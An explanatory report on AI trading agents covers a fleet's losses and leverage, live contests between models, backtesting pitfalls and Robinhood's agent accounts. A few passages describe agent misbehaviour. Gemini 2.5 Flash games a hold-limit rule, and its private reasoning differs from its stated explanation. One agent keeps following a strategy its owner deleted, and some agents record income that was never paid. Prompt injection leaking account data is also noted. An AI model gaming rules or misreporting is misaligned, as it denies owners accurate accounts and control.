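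The 38-point gap in accounts ahead is much harder to attribute to chance, but it comes from a single week. Bitcoin fell 2.59 per cent in roughly the same week, and six of seven single-asset indices fell, according to CF Benchmarks' *Digital Assets Decline Despite Cooling Inflation* (2026). The agents bet on rises more often than the retail traders did, so the falling market probably explains part of the gap. The fleet's losses in June and July suggest a more lasting problem, though Barton and colleagues give no retail figures for those months.

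The retail sample may also be unusually successful. It consists of 1,961 traders from Hyperliquid's public leaderboard with accounts between $1,000 and $100,000. Trading Strategy's *LeaderboardEntry*, a guide for programmers, describes the leaderboard as a list of traders who have opted in. BeInCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that only 135 of 1,000 sampled Hyperliquid traders were in profit, although that seems to refer to overall profit rather than one week's. Barton and colleagues don't explain why the weekly comparison includes 4,828 accounts when their sample had 1,961. The leaderboard lists account addresses, so some of these "retail traders" may be programs.

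Paper trading doesn't explain the agents' poor results, since its conditions were probably easier on balance than those the human traders faced. The simulator charged no slippage, which is normally a cost. It also left out funding, the regular payments between the two sides of a perpetual contract, which can be a cost or a gain.

A tournament run by Aster, another cryptocurrency exchange, had the opposite result. ForkLog's *Human Team Defeated by AI in Aster Trading Tournament* reports that 70 people and 30 AI agents each received $10,000. According to Aster's press release in The Daily Hodl (2026), the people lost 32.22 per cent overall and 43 per cent of them suffered liquidation, while the agents lost 4.48 per cent, with no liquidations. But people who are given a deposit and compete for a ranking have good reason to gamble, and one of them did finish first, with a profit of $13,650. The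 tournament therefore seems to have measured appetite for risk more than skill. Aster also both organised and publicised it.

### The same leverage in calm and wild markets

The DXAP agents' clearest fault was that they did not reduce their bets in more volatile markets. Barton and colleagues measured each market's volatility when an agent entered it, using the standard deviation of the previous 24 hourly returns. They then divided 6,400 closed positions into six equal bands by volatility. Median leverage was 5 in every band, although prices in the most volatile band moved 5.7 times as much as in the calmest. Positions were also somewhat larger in more volatile markets, with a median value of $3,500 in the calmest band and $5,000 in the most volatile.

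At leverage 5, a 20 per cent fall wipes out an agent's whole stake. In the calmest band, the hourly standard deviation was about 0.31 per cent. If hourly moves are independent, the daily figure is √24 times as large, or about 1.5 per cent, so a 20 per cent fall is about 13 daily standard deviations. In the most volatile band, the hourly figure was 1.75 per cent and the daily figure about 8.6 per cent, so the same fall is only 2.3 standard deviations. An agent in that band would have had to cut its leverage from 5 to about 0.9 to face the same risk as in the calmest band.

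In practice liquidation comes sooner. According to Hyperliquid's *Liquidations*, a trader must keep a maintenance margin of between 1.25 and 16.7 per cent of the position's value, depending on the asset. By its formula, a bet on a rising price with leverage of 5 is closed after a fall of about 19 per cent for the assets with the lowest margin, and about 11 per cent for those with the highest margin that still allow this leverage. DXRG's simulator used a margin of 0.4 per cent for every asset, so positions with leverage of 5 could survive falls of almost 20 per cent. Real trading would probably have produced more liquidations than the simulator recorded.

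Even so, 0.7 per cent of positions ended in liquidation in the calmest band and 4.3 per cent in the most volatile. The rate didn't rise steadily, having already reached 4.6 per cent in the third band, but the median result worsened with each step up in volatility, from a loss of 10.6 basis points to one of 98.2. The median also worsened as volatility rose when Barton and colleagues excluded liquidated positions.

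Leverage of 5 probably does not fully explain the liquidations. In August, agents typically held a position for about two hours. The standard deviation over two hours in the most volatile band is about 2.5 per cent, so a 20 per cent fall would be eight standard deviations. Many of the liquidated positions must have stayed open much longer, met a sudden jump in price, or had far more leverage than the median.

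### One risky configuration

Liquidations ended 205 of the 6,400 positions (3.2 per cent) but accounted for 74 per cent of gross losses. Of the 205, 128 (62 per cent) came from agents with momentum strategies, which bet that a recent price move will continue, and with the trade-frequency slider at its maximum. These agents opened about 11 per cent of all positions, and roughly 18 per cent of their positions ended in liquidation, compared with about 1.4 per cent of all others. Momentum agents with lower frequency settings had no liquidations in 411 positions.

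Barton and colleagues conclude that the risk came more from the owners' choices at set-up than from bad decisions by the model in the moment. The pattern is strong, since seventy different agents traded with this combination and the difference remains when comparing positions from the same day. But owners picked their own settings, and those who wanted constant momentum trading may also have asked for high leverage. When an owner's written strategy named a level of leverage, agents followed it closely, with a correlation of 0.84. It is therefore unclear how much turning down the frequency slider alone would have helped.

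DXRG tried to reduce the risk with a prompt that required the model to calculate, before opening a position, how far the price could move before liquidation. Agents stated this distance on 45 per cent of the turns when they opened a position, but chose the same position sizes as when they did not state it. Positions with a stated distance were liquidated 5.8 per cent of the time, against 1.2 per cent for the others. The calculation seems unlikely to have caused the liquidations. Barton and colleagues suggest that agents stated the distance when they were already planning an aggressive trade.

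The calculation failed because its result did not restrict the order. The owner's settings had largely fixed the leverage, and the model could record a dangerously short distance and still place the order. A check in code could have refused the order or reduced its leverage.

The harder part of such a check is finding a good rule for what to refuse. DXRG tested a small, separate model that read orders after the agent had written them and flagged the riskiest tenth. It caught 71 of the 205 liquidations, compared with 57 for a statistical model that used 25 measurements of the market and the account. About eight in nine flagged orders did not end in liquidation, so blocking them all would have stopped many ordinary trades. Limiting leverage in volatile markets is cruder but doesn't require predicting which trades will fail.

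### What a fixed stop and target changed

Barton and colleagues also tested a simple exit rule on the recorded positions. When an agent opens a position, the rule adds a stop order that closes it after the price moves 2 per cent against the agent, and a target order that closes it after a 4 per cent move in the agent's favour. Compared with what the agents did, the rule improved the result by 39 basis points a position (uncertainty interval about 21 to 57), or about $20 on a $5,000 position.

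About 60 per cent of the improvement came from the 205 positions that had ended in liquidation. A stop at 2 per cent closes a position long before a fall of 11 or 20 per cent can wipe out the stake. The rule also improved the other positions by an average of 16.6 basis points, but it did not make the fleet profitable. The best of the 16 exit rules that Barton and colleagues tried lost an average of 9.5 basis points a position, with an interval that included zero.

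The 39-point figure also depends on the simulator. A real stop order can execute at a much worse price than the trader set, particularly during sudden falls, when it matters most. Like the agents, the stop also doesn't adjust for volatility, since 2 per cent is more than six hourly standard deviations in the calmest band and just over one in the most volatile. Widening the stop in volatile markets, the obvious remedy, made results there worse by about 69 basis points a position when Barton and colleagues tried it.

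In the live system, an error involving a limit on the number of triggers left 24 of the 35 positions opened during one 48-hour period without a protective stop order. The harness had treated each position and its stop as separate requests, and only the first went through. Barton and colleagues now recommend a single order that either opens the position with its stop or doesn't open it at all.

They also argue that agents often found profitable trades and then failed to keep the profit. In 43.2 per cent of positions, the price moved at least 3 per cent in the agent's favour within 24 hours, and almost half of those positions closed at a loss. Much of this may be ordinary randomness. A price moving at random, with the volatility measured in each of the six bands, would reach 3 per cent in the agent's favour within a day about 42 per cent of the time. The agents may therefore have had very little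 skill at picking trades, in which case better exits would have preserved little profit.

### The on-screen list and the deleted instructions

Each turn, the harness showed the agent a list of nine assets: the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most heavily traded. Agents opened 46.5 per cent of their positions in assets on the list, compared with the 8.9 per cent expected if they had chosen at random from the available assets. That alone doesn't show that the list caused the choices, because agents might have looked for big movers anyway.

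The list's cut-off provides a better test. The list included the third-biggest gainer but not the fourth, although the two were usually in much the same state. Agents chose the third 290 times and the fourth 160 times. After allowing for the general effect of rank, Barton and colleagues estimate that being listed made agents 1.75 times as likely to choose an asset. This is the best causal evidence in their study because it isolates the effect of one decision by the screen's designers.

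The list's financial effect was much smaller. Barton and colleagues estimate that it cost the fleet between nothing and $17,000. Agents tended to buy assets that had just risen, but prices showed no clear movement either way over the next four hours.

Agents' stored memories could cause more trouble. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and it was still citing the deleted text three weeks later. The most likely explanation is that the agent had copied the strategy into its notes, which the harness kept feeding back to it after the owner changed the official instructions. A limit on position size would not have caught this, because each trade could be valid without following any current instruction.

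Other agents recorded income from funding payments that the simulator never made. The system also regularly prompted agents to shorten their notes, but 40 per cent of the attempts made the notes longer. Agents that wrote to memory more often tended to lose more, but the correlation was weak (−0.2), and agents that were losing money may have had more to write about.

### Does the harness matter more than the model?

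Barton and colleagues argue that the system around the model determined behaviour more than the model's own reasoning did. Part of their evidence is a replay test from June, in which they gave three frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and two versions of Qwen3.7, the same 416 situations that the fleet had faced over seven days. They scored each choice by its regret, meaning how far its result fell short of the best available. The models' average regret ranged only from 263.3 to 264.4 basis points, and no difference between them was statistically significant.

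The models did differ in consistency. In a version of the test where they had to open a position, each model faced every situation three times. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35 per cent of situations, and the Qwen models changed theirs in about 90 to 95 per cent. All three models chose about as well as chance, so Claude's greater consistency did not improve its results. Running the 416 situations cost $203.61 with Claude and $8.25 with the cheaper Qwen model, so DXRG had good reason to keep using Qwen.

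The replay is weak evidence that models matter less than the harness. When every model performs at chance, the results can't show which is better. The replay also tested only the choice of trade, while the most expensive faults in the live fleet were in leverage and exits. A model that reduced its leverage after calculating the liquidation distance could have avoided many of the losses.

The fleet provides little evidence about the effect of the model, since 86 of the 91 agents active on 22 July used the same one, Qwen3.7-plus. Differences between those 86 must have come from their owners, prompts, markets or luck. Barton and colleagues also count the owner's sliders as part of the machinery, which makes the claim easier to support. But in their own results, the sliders didn't always override written instructions. DXAP agents used the leverage named in the written strategy, and often traded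 more than the frequency slider allowed when the strategy called for it.

Luck is also a problem in comparisons this small. When DXRG gave groups of agents identical prompts, the groups' results still differed by about $3,500. The finding about the riskiest configuration depends on 128 liquidations, nearly all of them probably simulated. DXRG builds the harness, so it has an interest in concluding that improvement comes from harnesses, though it withdrew three of its own earlier claims. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that changes to the order system could reduce this fleet's losses without a better model.

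Outside evidence is mixed. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026) had agents build prediction models from disguised futures data and stake virtual money on them. With the same prompts, agents using Claude Opus 5.5 returned an average of 20.2 per cent, compared with 2.2 per cent for those using GPT-5.6 Sol. Half of the GPT agents never placed a stake, but weaker predictions explained most of the gap. In a separate test of four Claude models, however, the choice of model explained less than half of the variation between runs on seven of ten prompts. Bencsik and colleagues also run their own platform, and none of the agents in their controlled experiments beat its benchmark.

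In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran four agent designs with each of five models in simulated trading for two months. They concluded that the design mattered more than the model, but their results for Tesla shares show that the model's effect varied greatly between designs. One design lost 29.15 per cent with every model, so the model evidently had no influence on its trades. Another lost 38.72 per cent with GPT-4.1 and gained 21.91 per cent with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

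## Live trading contests between AI models

Live trading contests give several AI models the same harness, instructions, data and starting money, then compare their returns. Any differences should therefore come from the models or from luck. Returns have differed widely, but most contests lasted only a few weeks, and a model that won one often did badly in the next.

### Alpha Arena

Nof1, a US research company, launched Alpha Arena on 18 October 2025, giving six AI models $10,000 each in real money to trade perpetual futures on Hyperliquid for 17 days without human intervention. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the harness called each model every two to three minutes with recent prices, technical indicators and the state of its account. The model could bet on a rise or a fall in any of six cryptocurrencies, hold, or close a position. For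 each new position, it had to set a profit target, a stop-loss and a condition that would void the plan. The models received no news and no history of their earlier decisions.

The models also paid real trading fees, which dominated the results in early trials because the models kept taking gains too small to cover them. Nof1 responded by introducing leverage and rewriting the prompt to encourage fewer, larger positions, so the risks the models took were partly Nof1's choice.

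Qwen3-Max gained 22.3 per cent and DeepSeek v3.1 gained 4.9 per cent. The other four models lost money, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 down 30.8 per cent, Grok 4 down 45.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro down 56.7 and GPT-5 down 62.7. These figures come from *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), an overview on the Chinese news site Sina (新浪网). ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists closing balances shared by Nof1's founder, which imply losses of 42 per cent for Claude and 59 per cent for GPT-5. The top three and last place are the same in both reports.

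The standings could change quickly. In one trade, Claude bought $67,000 worth of bitcoin when it had about $10,300 in its account. The price rose 2.8 per cent to Claude's target within 16 hours, and the trade earned about $1,840, or 18 per cent of the account. Just over two days into the contest, Claude was up 23 per cent, slightly more than Qwen's winning return two weeks later.

Nof1 ran a second round, Season 1.5, from 20 November to early December 2025. Eight models traded tokens that follow large US technology stocks and the Nasdaq-100 index. Each model had $10,000 for each of four parallel competitions: a baseline, one with strict stops, one that displayed the rivals' standings, and one with looser leverage limits. Only six of the 32 accounts made money, and all 32 together lost about a third of the $320,000.

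Grok 4.20 won, gaining 12.1 per cent across the four competitions and 34.6 per cent in the one with visible standings. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek v3.1, the only models to profit in the first season, were each down about 40 per cent shortly after the close, according to balances reported by Aigazine.

Neither season had a benchmark, such as an account that bought and held the assets. Nof1 plans to add one, but its next season had not begun by late November 2026.

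### The Hong Kong contest and AI-Trader

HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) describes a currency contest that began in April 2026. Ten models started with $100,000 each and traded major currency pairs, a US share index and precious metals at live prices. After six weeks, returns ranged from a 9.9 per cent gain for Qwen3.5 Plus to a 15.1 per cent loss for DeepSeek V3.2. The announcement doesn't give a benchmark or trading costs, or state whether the money was real. It names Qwen as the most profitable model in one passage and Kimi K2.5 in another. The abstract of *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*, by Jiang, Li and colleagues, lists Qwen first.

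*AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) included benchmarks. The researchers gave six models tools to check prices, search for news and trade in three markets in October and November 2025. The paper refers to "real economic consequences", but the money was apparently simulated, because the tools run on a simulated clock and update the agent's recorded holdings and cash.

| Contest | Money | Length | Best and worst returns | Benchmark |
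|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first season | Real | 17 days | +22.3% to −62.7% | None |
| Alpha Arena, Season 1.5 | Real | 2 weeks | 6 of 32 accounts in profit | None |
| Hong Kong currency contest | Not stated | 6 weeks | +9.9% to −15.1% | None given |
| AI-Trader, US shares | Apparently simulated | 38 days | +9.6% to −0.1% | +1.9% |
| AI-Trader, Chinese shares | Apparently simulated | 38 days | +1.3% to −3.9% | +1.7% |
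| AI-Trader, cryptocurrency | Apparently simulated | 14 days | −12.2% to −18.6% | −14.3% |

Four of the 18 AI-Trader results beat the benchmark. Qwen3-Max came last or second to last in all three markets, during roughly the same weeks that it won Alpha Arena.

Three of the four successes were in US shares, and Fan and colleagues conclude that agents beat the market more easily where trading is highly liquid. But 38 days is a short period from which to draw that conclusion. The best model in US shares, MiniMax-M2, beat its benchmark by 7.7 percentage points. Its returns had an annual standard deviation of about 25 per cent, or about 8.5 percentage points over 28 trading days, so its lead could be luck, particularly as it was the best of six models.

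### How long it takes to tell skill from luck

The Sharpe ratio is a trader's average return above cash divided by the standard deviation of those returns, both usually measured over a year. If returns are independent, the expected gain grows in proportion to time, while its standard deviation grows with the square root of time. The expected t-statistic after T years, which is the number of standard errors by which the gain exceeds zero, is therefore the Sharpe ratio times √T.

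A good trader, with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1, needs four years to reach a t-statistic of 2. After two weeks the t-statistic would be √(14/365), or about 0.2, and the trader would do worse than cash in about 42 per cent of two-week contests. Reaching a t-statistic of 2 in two weeks would take a true Sharpe ratio of about 10.

Rankings are little better as evidence of skill. If this trader entered a 17-day contest against five traders with no skill, and all six had independent and equally variable results, the skilled trader would win about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent by chance alone.

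Leverage multiplies the average return and the standard deviation by the same factor, so before costs and liquidations it does not change the t-statistic. Nof1 argues that leverage speeds up feedback, but the large gains and losses it produces sooner give no more information about skill.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured the role of chance by running the same models repeatedly on past US share prices. Two runs of one model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst of the six models differed by only 8.7 points in the 2026 period, so a contest that runs each model once can't distinguish between most of them.

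Wang also estimated each run's alpha, the return left after accounting for the market's movement and common styles such as holding growth stocks. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. That alone is weak evidence, because a typical run would have needed an alpha of about 14 per cent a year to be significant. The average alpha across all runs, which is more informative, was −2.3 per cent a year, with an interval from −4.7 to 0.1 per cent.

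A better test is to judge individual decisions, since one run contains many of them. Wang compared each purchase and sale with the same trade in a random stock from the same sector on the same day. The agents' runs ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where 50 would mean no skill. The models were small or mid-sized, so stronger ones may do better. More contests should use this method.

Flat Circle, which follows 11 live contests with AI models, found a positive median return in only two, according to 新浪网. Results from several contests are stronger evidence than any single ranking, though contests held in the same months share the same rising or falling markets. The one-week comparison between DXAP agents and retail traders has the same weakness.

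### Look-ahead in backtests

A backtest, which replays past prices, can cover years in an afternoon, but it is vulnerable to look-ahead, where the agent uses information that nobody had at the time. A language model can do this by recalling its training data, which for a model trained on text from 2025 includes accounts of share prices in 2022.

Wang tested whether GPT-5.6 Luna remembered past stock prices by asking it, without giving it any data, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, and it got the direction right 75 per cent of the time, against 53 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after the model's training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, too uncertain to rule out zero. A good result on 2022 prices may therefore reflect recall rather than forecasting. Wang's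 benchmark tries to reduce recall by replacing company names and dates with codes.

Timing errors can also inflate backtest results. Many backtests match news to prices by date, so they can pair a headline published at 16:05 with the closing price from 16:00. Wang tested a simple rule that bought after good earnings headlines and bet on a fall after bad ones. The rule earned 32 basis points a trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by date, but lost 6.7 basis points a trade when he matched them by the minute and made the rule wait for the next day's opening price.

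A live contest avoids both problems because the future prices don't exist yet. But nobody can repeat it, so a model released next year can't be tested on the same trading days. Longer live tests with several copies of each model would be an improvement.

### A 34.5 per cent gain without a language model

*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trading system it describes gained 34.5 per cent in a paper-trading account between 11 March and 28 August 2026, against 14.4 per cent for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The system is designed to combine language models with fixed rules, but no language model directed the account during that period.

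The rules rank stocks by their returns over the past one and three months and aim to hold the top ten, with at most 25 per cent of the money in each. Two analysts, both using Claude Haiku 4.5, are supposed to contribute. One scores company news, and the other assesses the wider economy to help determine how much cash the account holds. If an analyst's reply is unusable, ordinary code calculates a fallback score, using a list of positive and negative words for company news and market data for the economy. The account used these fallbacks throughout.

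In Wang's tests, a simple trend-following rule gained 19.0 per cent from January to November 2026, while no language model averaged more than 8.1 per cent. The account's gain therefore came from a momentum rule in a period that suited it. The account also took much more risk than the index fund. Its largest fall from a peak was 26.8 per cent, against 6.3 per cent for the fund, and its Sharpe ratio was lower.

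Jia and colleagues later replayed the period with the analysts switched on. The version without them and the two versions with them all returned between 55.5 and 58.7 per cent. The replay with the highest return let the economic analyst set the cash reserve, but the analyst chose 5 per cent on nearly every date, and a fixed 5 per cent reserve did about as well. The news analyst could not change which stocks the system selected that day and barely changed their weights. Over the dates they shared, the replays returned 25.8 percentage points more than the real paper-trading account, so the simulated returns are probably too high.

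### Scoring rule-following separately from profit

An agent can follow its instructions perfectly and still lose money because the instructions are bad. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) therefore scored instruction-following and profitability separately. They work for Hygentra, a company that sells trading agents, and studied 2,627 positions that four of its agents closed between February and August 2026. About 18 per cent involved real orders on Hyperliquid, all from 21 July onwards, and the rest were simulated at live prices. The results include an assumed fee of 0.09 per cent per round trip but exclude funding payments.

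Each position had a stop, set when it opened. To measure how well the agents followed the rules, Naja and colleagues expressed each loss as a percentage of the entry price and calculated how much of the total loss went beyond the stops. They found that 97.5 per cent of the total stayed within them. The agents also did not widen their stops after losing trades, and 23 of 24 runs kept to the limit of five open positions.

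All four agents scored well on these tests, including one that lost money. That agent, a momentum trader, won 42.5 per cent of its trades. Given its average win and loss, it needed to win about 44.7 per cent to break even. The most profitable agent, which bet on prices reversing, won 55.1 per cent and needed 46.1 per cent.

The high score for rule-following is weaker evidence about the models than it appears, because a model chose the asset, direction, stop and target, but ordinary software carried out the exits. Between 13 and 25 August, during a system migration, a configuration flag turned off that software's stops and targets. The test is still useful to a customer, who needs the whole system to work, but it can't show that a model would obey a stop if nothing enforced it.

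The profit is also uncertain. The average gain across all positions was 0.050 per cent, so an additional cost of that size would have erased it. The gain is less than two standard errors above zero even if every position is treated as independent, and many positions overlapped.

### Differences in how the models trade

The contests show more about how the models trade than about how skilled they are, because a model can make hundreds of trades in a few weeks. Gemini 2.5 Pro made 238 trades in Alpha Arena's first season, while Qwen made 43. In the Hong Kong contest, HKU Business School counted more than 1,000 trades each for Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, and about 200 for Grok. More trading did not reliably bring higher returns. Grok was also typically the least active model in Nof1's early trials, which hints at a lasting tendency, although the contests used different versions.

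Other habits changed with the setting. Qwen made 43 trades and then, a few weeks later, 1,418 in a single Season 1.5 competition, which a customer could not have predicted from the earlier number. Grok made 158 trades in that competition with the same prompt.

Models also differed in how much risk they took. Nof1 found that Qwen consistently took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's, and that Claude rarely bet on prices falling. Qwen also reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, but confidence seemed unrelated to results. In Hong Kong, GPT-5.4 kept its positions small and finished close to where it started, while Gemini and DeepSeek used more leverage and their accounts fell further along the way.

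Many models shared some weaknesses. In Wang's replay of the 2020 crash, the agents had 69 per cent of their money in shares at the market's peak and 14 per cent at its lowest point. By the end of June, after most of the recovery, they had bought enough to bring the figure back to only 42 per cent.

Small changes in wording or format could alter decisions considerably. Several models misread prices that Nof1 listed from newest to oldest, even when the prompt explained the order. When Jia and colleagues asked their AI economic analyst for a shorter reply, its recommended action matched its original one on only 51 per cent of dates, although its numerical scores barely changed.

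Models followed some instructions reliably. Wang added a rule to GPT-5.6 Luna's prompt to hold 30 per cent cash in uncertain or falling markets, and the share of its money in stocks fell in all six comparisons, by about 30 percentage points on average. Nof1 had less success with a rule that allowed at most three "hold" decisions in a row. Gemini 2.5 Flash submitted a new trading plan to satisfy the rule, then went back to holding. Nof1 regards this as gaming the rule, and the model's private reasoning did differ from its submitted explanation. But the rule was also poor because it pushed the agent to act when it had found no reason to trade.

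## Robinhood opens customer accounts to AI agents

Since 27 May 2026, customers of the US brokerage Robinhood have been able to let an AI agent trade with their own money, unlike in Alpha Arena, where Nof1 supplied the money. In the first version, a beta test, Robinhood let customers connect an outside agent such as Claude or ChatGPT. It now also offers agents inside its app.

### Connecting an outside agent

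A customer adds the address of Robinhood's MCP server to the agent's settings, logs in, opens a separate "agentic" account and deposits money in it. Robinhood's early guide, *Trading with your agent*, lists ten functions that the agent can then call. Eight look up information or run a simulation, such as fetching share prices or testing an order for warnings, and the other two place and cancel orders. At that stage, agents could buy and sell shares but could not bet on a price falling.

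Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* includes a sample instruction to buy $100 of a company's shares every time the price falls by 2 per cent or more in a day. To carry it out, an agent might fetch the price, check the available cash, simulate the order and then place it. Robinhood notifies the customer of every trade. The instruction sets no limit on total spending, so an agent following it with $1,000 would spend it all in ten trading days if the shares fell by 2 per cent each day.

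### What the separate account protects

The customer in that example could lose at most $1,000, however much they held elsewhere at Robinhood, because the agent can trade only in the account opened for it. The early list of functions included none for moving money, so the agent could not add money to its own account. Like the maximum trade size in DX Terminal Pro, this limit applies regardless of what the model outputs.

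Axios' *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card* (2026) reported that a customer could lose everything in the account, citing Robinhood's own risk warning. Losses could exceed the deposit if the agent could trade with borrowed money. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which set the terms for employees testing the in-app agent before its release, allowed for margin accounts, in which the broker lends the trader money. Those terms were not for customers, so it is unclear whether customers' agents can borrow too.

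The separation protects financial data much less. A connected agent can read account numbers, holdings, balances, transactions and watchlists across all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, including those it cannot trade in. Once the customer shares this data with an AI company, that company's terms govern it. The broad access lets an agent answer questions about a whole portfolio, such as whether it depends too heavily on one industry, which Robinhood suggests asking.

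It also makes prompt injection more serious, because Robinhood suggests that agents study news and social media, and a customer's agent may have other tools, such as e-mail, that could send the data out. Keeping the deposit small does not protect against such a leak.

Robinhood restricted data access more tightly for its Agentic Credit Card, which it launched the same day. The agent gets a virtual card with a spending limit and, by default, cannot see the customer's main card number or any other Robinhood account information. Customers can also require the agent to get their approval for every purchase. A similar default for trading would suit anyone who wants an agent to run one small strategy and doesn't need it to see their other savings.

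### From US shares to agents inside the app

The range of things an agent can trade has grown quickly, according to Robinhood's announcements, the technology news site The Information and the financial comparison site Finder.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 27 May | Outside agents can trade US shares and spend with a virtual credit card |
| By late July | Agents can also trade options; Robinhood says crypto will follow |
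| 29 September | Robinhood announces its own in-app agents and repeating instructions called Loops |
| 27 October | Robinhood's chief executive tells investors that in-app agent trading is live |
| By mid-November | Agents can trade crypto, but not futures or event contracts; Loops are still "coming soon" |

Options are contracts to buy or sell an asset at a set price by a set date, and they can expire worthless. Agents cannot combine several options in one order, or transfer or lend crypto. Robinhood plans to add futures, which would be a larger step because they allow the kind of leverage that contributed to the DXAP fleet's large losses.

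The in-app version, called Robinhood Agents, may change who uses agents more than what the agents can do. Robinhood (2026) described the May version as a tool for "tech-savvy customers" and the new one as suitable for anyone, regardless of familiarity with AI. A customer names the agent, opens the separate account and picks a model. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration that offered two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. People who set up their own agents in May probably understood the technology better than the average customer, so their experience may not predict how the in-app agents will turn out.

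Accounts of the launch differ. Roberts wrote on 29 September that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers would have access to the agents that week, while Robinhood announced the same day that eligible US customers would get them "soon". Four weeks later, chief executive Vlad Tenev told investors that customers could now trade through an agent without leaving the app, though he called the features early, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the call.

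Loops would let an agent, for example, check the market every morning or look for trades all night. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, the product page for the in-app agents, lists the feature as coming soon, as did Finder's guide in mid-November. The in-app agents had therefore launched by early December, but Robinhood's own feature for running them unattended probably had not. Outside agents could already trade on a schedule if the customer's software kept them running. In the employee test, scheduled tasks could run as often as once a minute.

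### What the growth figures measure

Customers had opened more than 70,000 agentic accounts by early July, and more than 150,000 customers had one by late September. Finder later reported Robinhood figures of about 200,000 customers and more than $1.6 billion traded. Growth has been fast, but 150,000 is only about 0.5 per cent of Robinhood's customers. The accounts held just over $250 million in late October, or about 0.06 per cent of the nearly $400 billion on the platform. That is roughly $1,250 to $1,700 per customer, depending on whether the number of customers in October was closer to 200,000 or 150,000.

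Open accounts are not necessarily used for trading, let alone autonomous trading. Abhishek Fatehpuria, who manages Robinhood's brokerage products, told The Information that some customers appeared to use the accounts mainly for research. Others were comparing an agent's results with their own or setting several agents against one another. The $1.6 billion figure covers only trading, but presumably includes orders that customers approved one by one.

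Robinhood also reported in September that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts misread this as the number of times agents were "transacting", but a request for a share price also counts as a use of a tool. The figure comes to about 200 uses a day for each of 150,000 customers. An agent could make about that many without placing an order: five requests every ten minutes during the six and a half hours that US exchanges are open would come to 195.

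The number of orders that agents placed without approval would be far more informative, especially alongside the number that customers later disputed. Robinhood should be able to count both, at least for its in-app agents.

### Approving trades

Customers review each trade an in-app agent proposes before it goes ahead, unless they turn approvals off. Outside agents had been able to trade without approval since May, as InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* reported at the time, although PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) presented this as new in October. The in-app default is more cautious, but Robinhood is offering the in-app agents to many more people.

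Robinhood said in May that outside agents would preview orders with customers "when appropriate". It also warned that an agent could trade without confirmation if the customer had told it not to ask. This leaves much of the checking to the agent and the software it runs in. Robinhood has since begun adding its own approval setting for these accounts, but according to Finder, some customers still did not have it by mid-November, more than five months after outside agents began trading.

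Requiring approval by default will work poorly with Loops. An agent that finds an opportunity at three in the morning has to wait for its owner to wake up, and the price may have moved by then. Customers who want the overnight trading that Robinhood advertises will have a strong reason to turn approvals off.

Robinhood advertises that customers can disconnect an agent with a single tap, but it also warns that AI-driven strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". Under the employee test terms, disabling the agent prevented new orders but did not cancel orders Robinhood had already received.

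### Who bears the losses

Under Robinhood's terms, customers who open an agentic account accept all the risk of their agent's orders and of what outside AI companies do with their data. They are also responsible for watching the account and making sure the agent works as they intended. Robinhood states that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents".

This wording is easier to defend for an agent that the customer brings than for one in Robinhood's own app. Robinhood applies it to both, but in the employee test terms it acknowledged providing the in-app agent's tools, skills, interface and account connection. These make up most of the harness, which can influence an agent's trades, as the on-screen list did in the DXAP fleet.

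Roberts reports that Robinhood does not consider hosting agents to be financial advice, and that it sees a customer who acts on an agent's suggestion as much like one who asked the internet or a friend. The comparison is weak because an agent, unlike a friend, can place the order. Whether hosting agents counts as advice matters because US rules require a broker that recommends an investment to an individual to act in that person's best interest. Roberts considers it unclear who would be legally liable if something went wrong.

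Robinhood says that after a bad trade, its support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did and help resolve disputes. That should be simpler for the in-app agents, because a customer using Claude or ChatGPT types the instructions into another company's software.

### The case for access and the objections to it

Robinhood argues that an official connection spares customers the workarounds and unofficial interfaces they would need elsewhere. This seems right, because someone determined to use a trading agent is safer with a separate account and a record of every order than with a program that logs in to their main account using their password.

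The company also claims that its agents give ordinary customers tools that only hedge funds and banks used to have. That may be true of the data, but it does not mean customers will earn more. Most accounts in Alpha Arena and DX Terminal Pro lost money, and Robinhood's growth figures do not include returns. In July, The Information judged that it was probably too early for the firms involved to tell how well the agents traded.

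A few more months will not settle the question for any one account, because it takes a long time to distinguish skill from luck. Robinhood could learn more by comparing each agentic account with the same customer's other accounts over the same days, then pooling the results. It would have to adjust for customers taking bigger risks with money set aside for an experiment.

Costs could matter a great deal in accounts this small. Robinhood sells extra data for its agents through Agent Apps, most of which cost $10 a month after a free trial. At the average balances above, a $10 subscription would cost 7 to 10 per cent of the account each year, and the most expensive, at $30 a month, would cost about three times as much. Customers who subscribe may well have larger balances. GPT-Luna is free to use until the end of 2026, but customers pay for the other models by usage.

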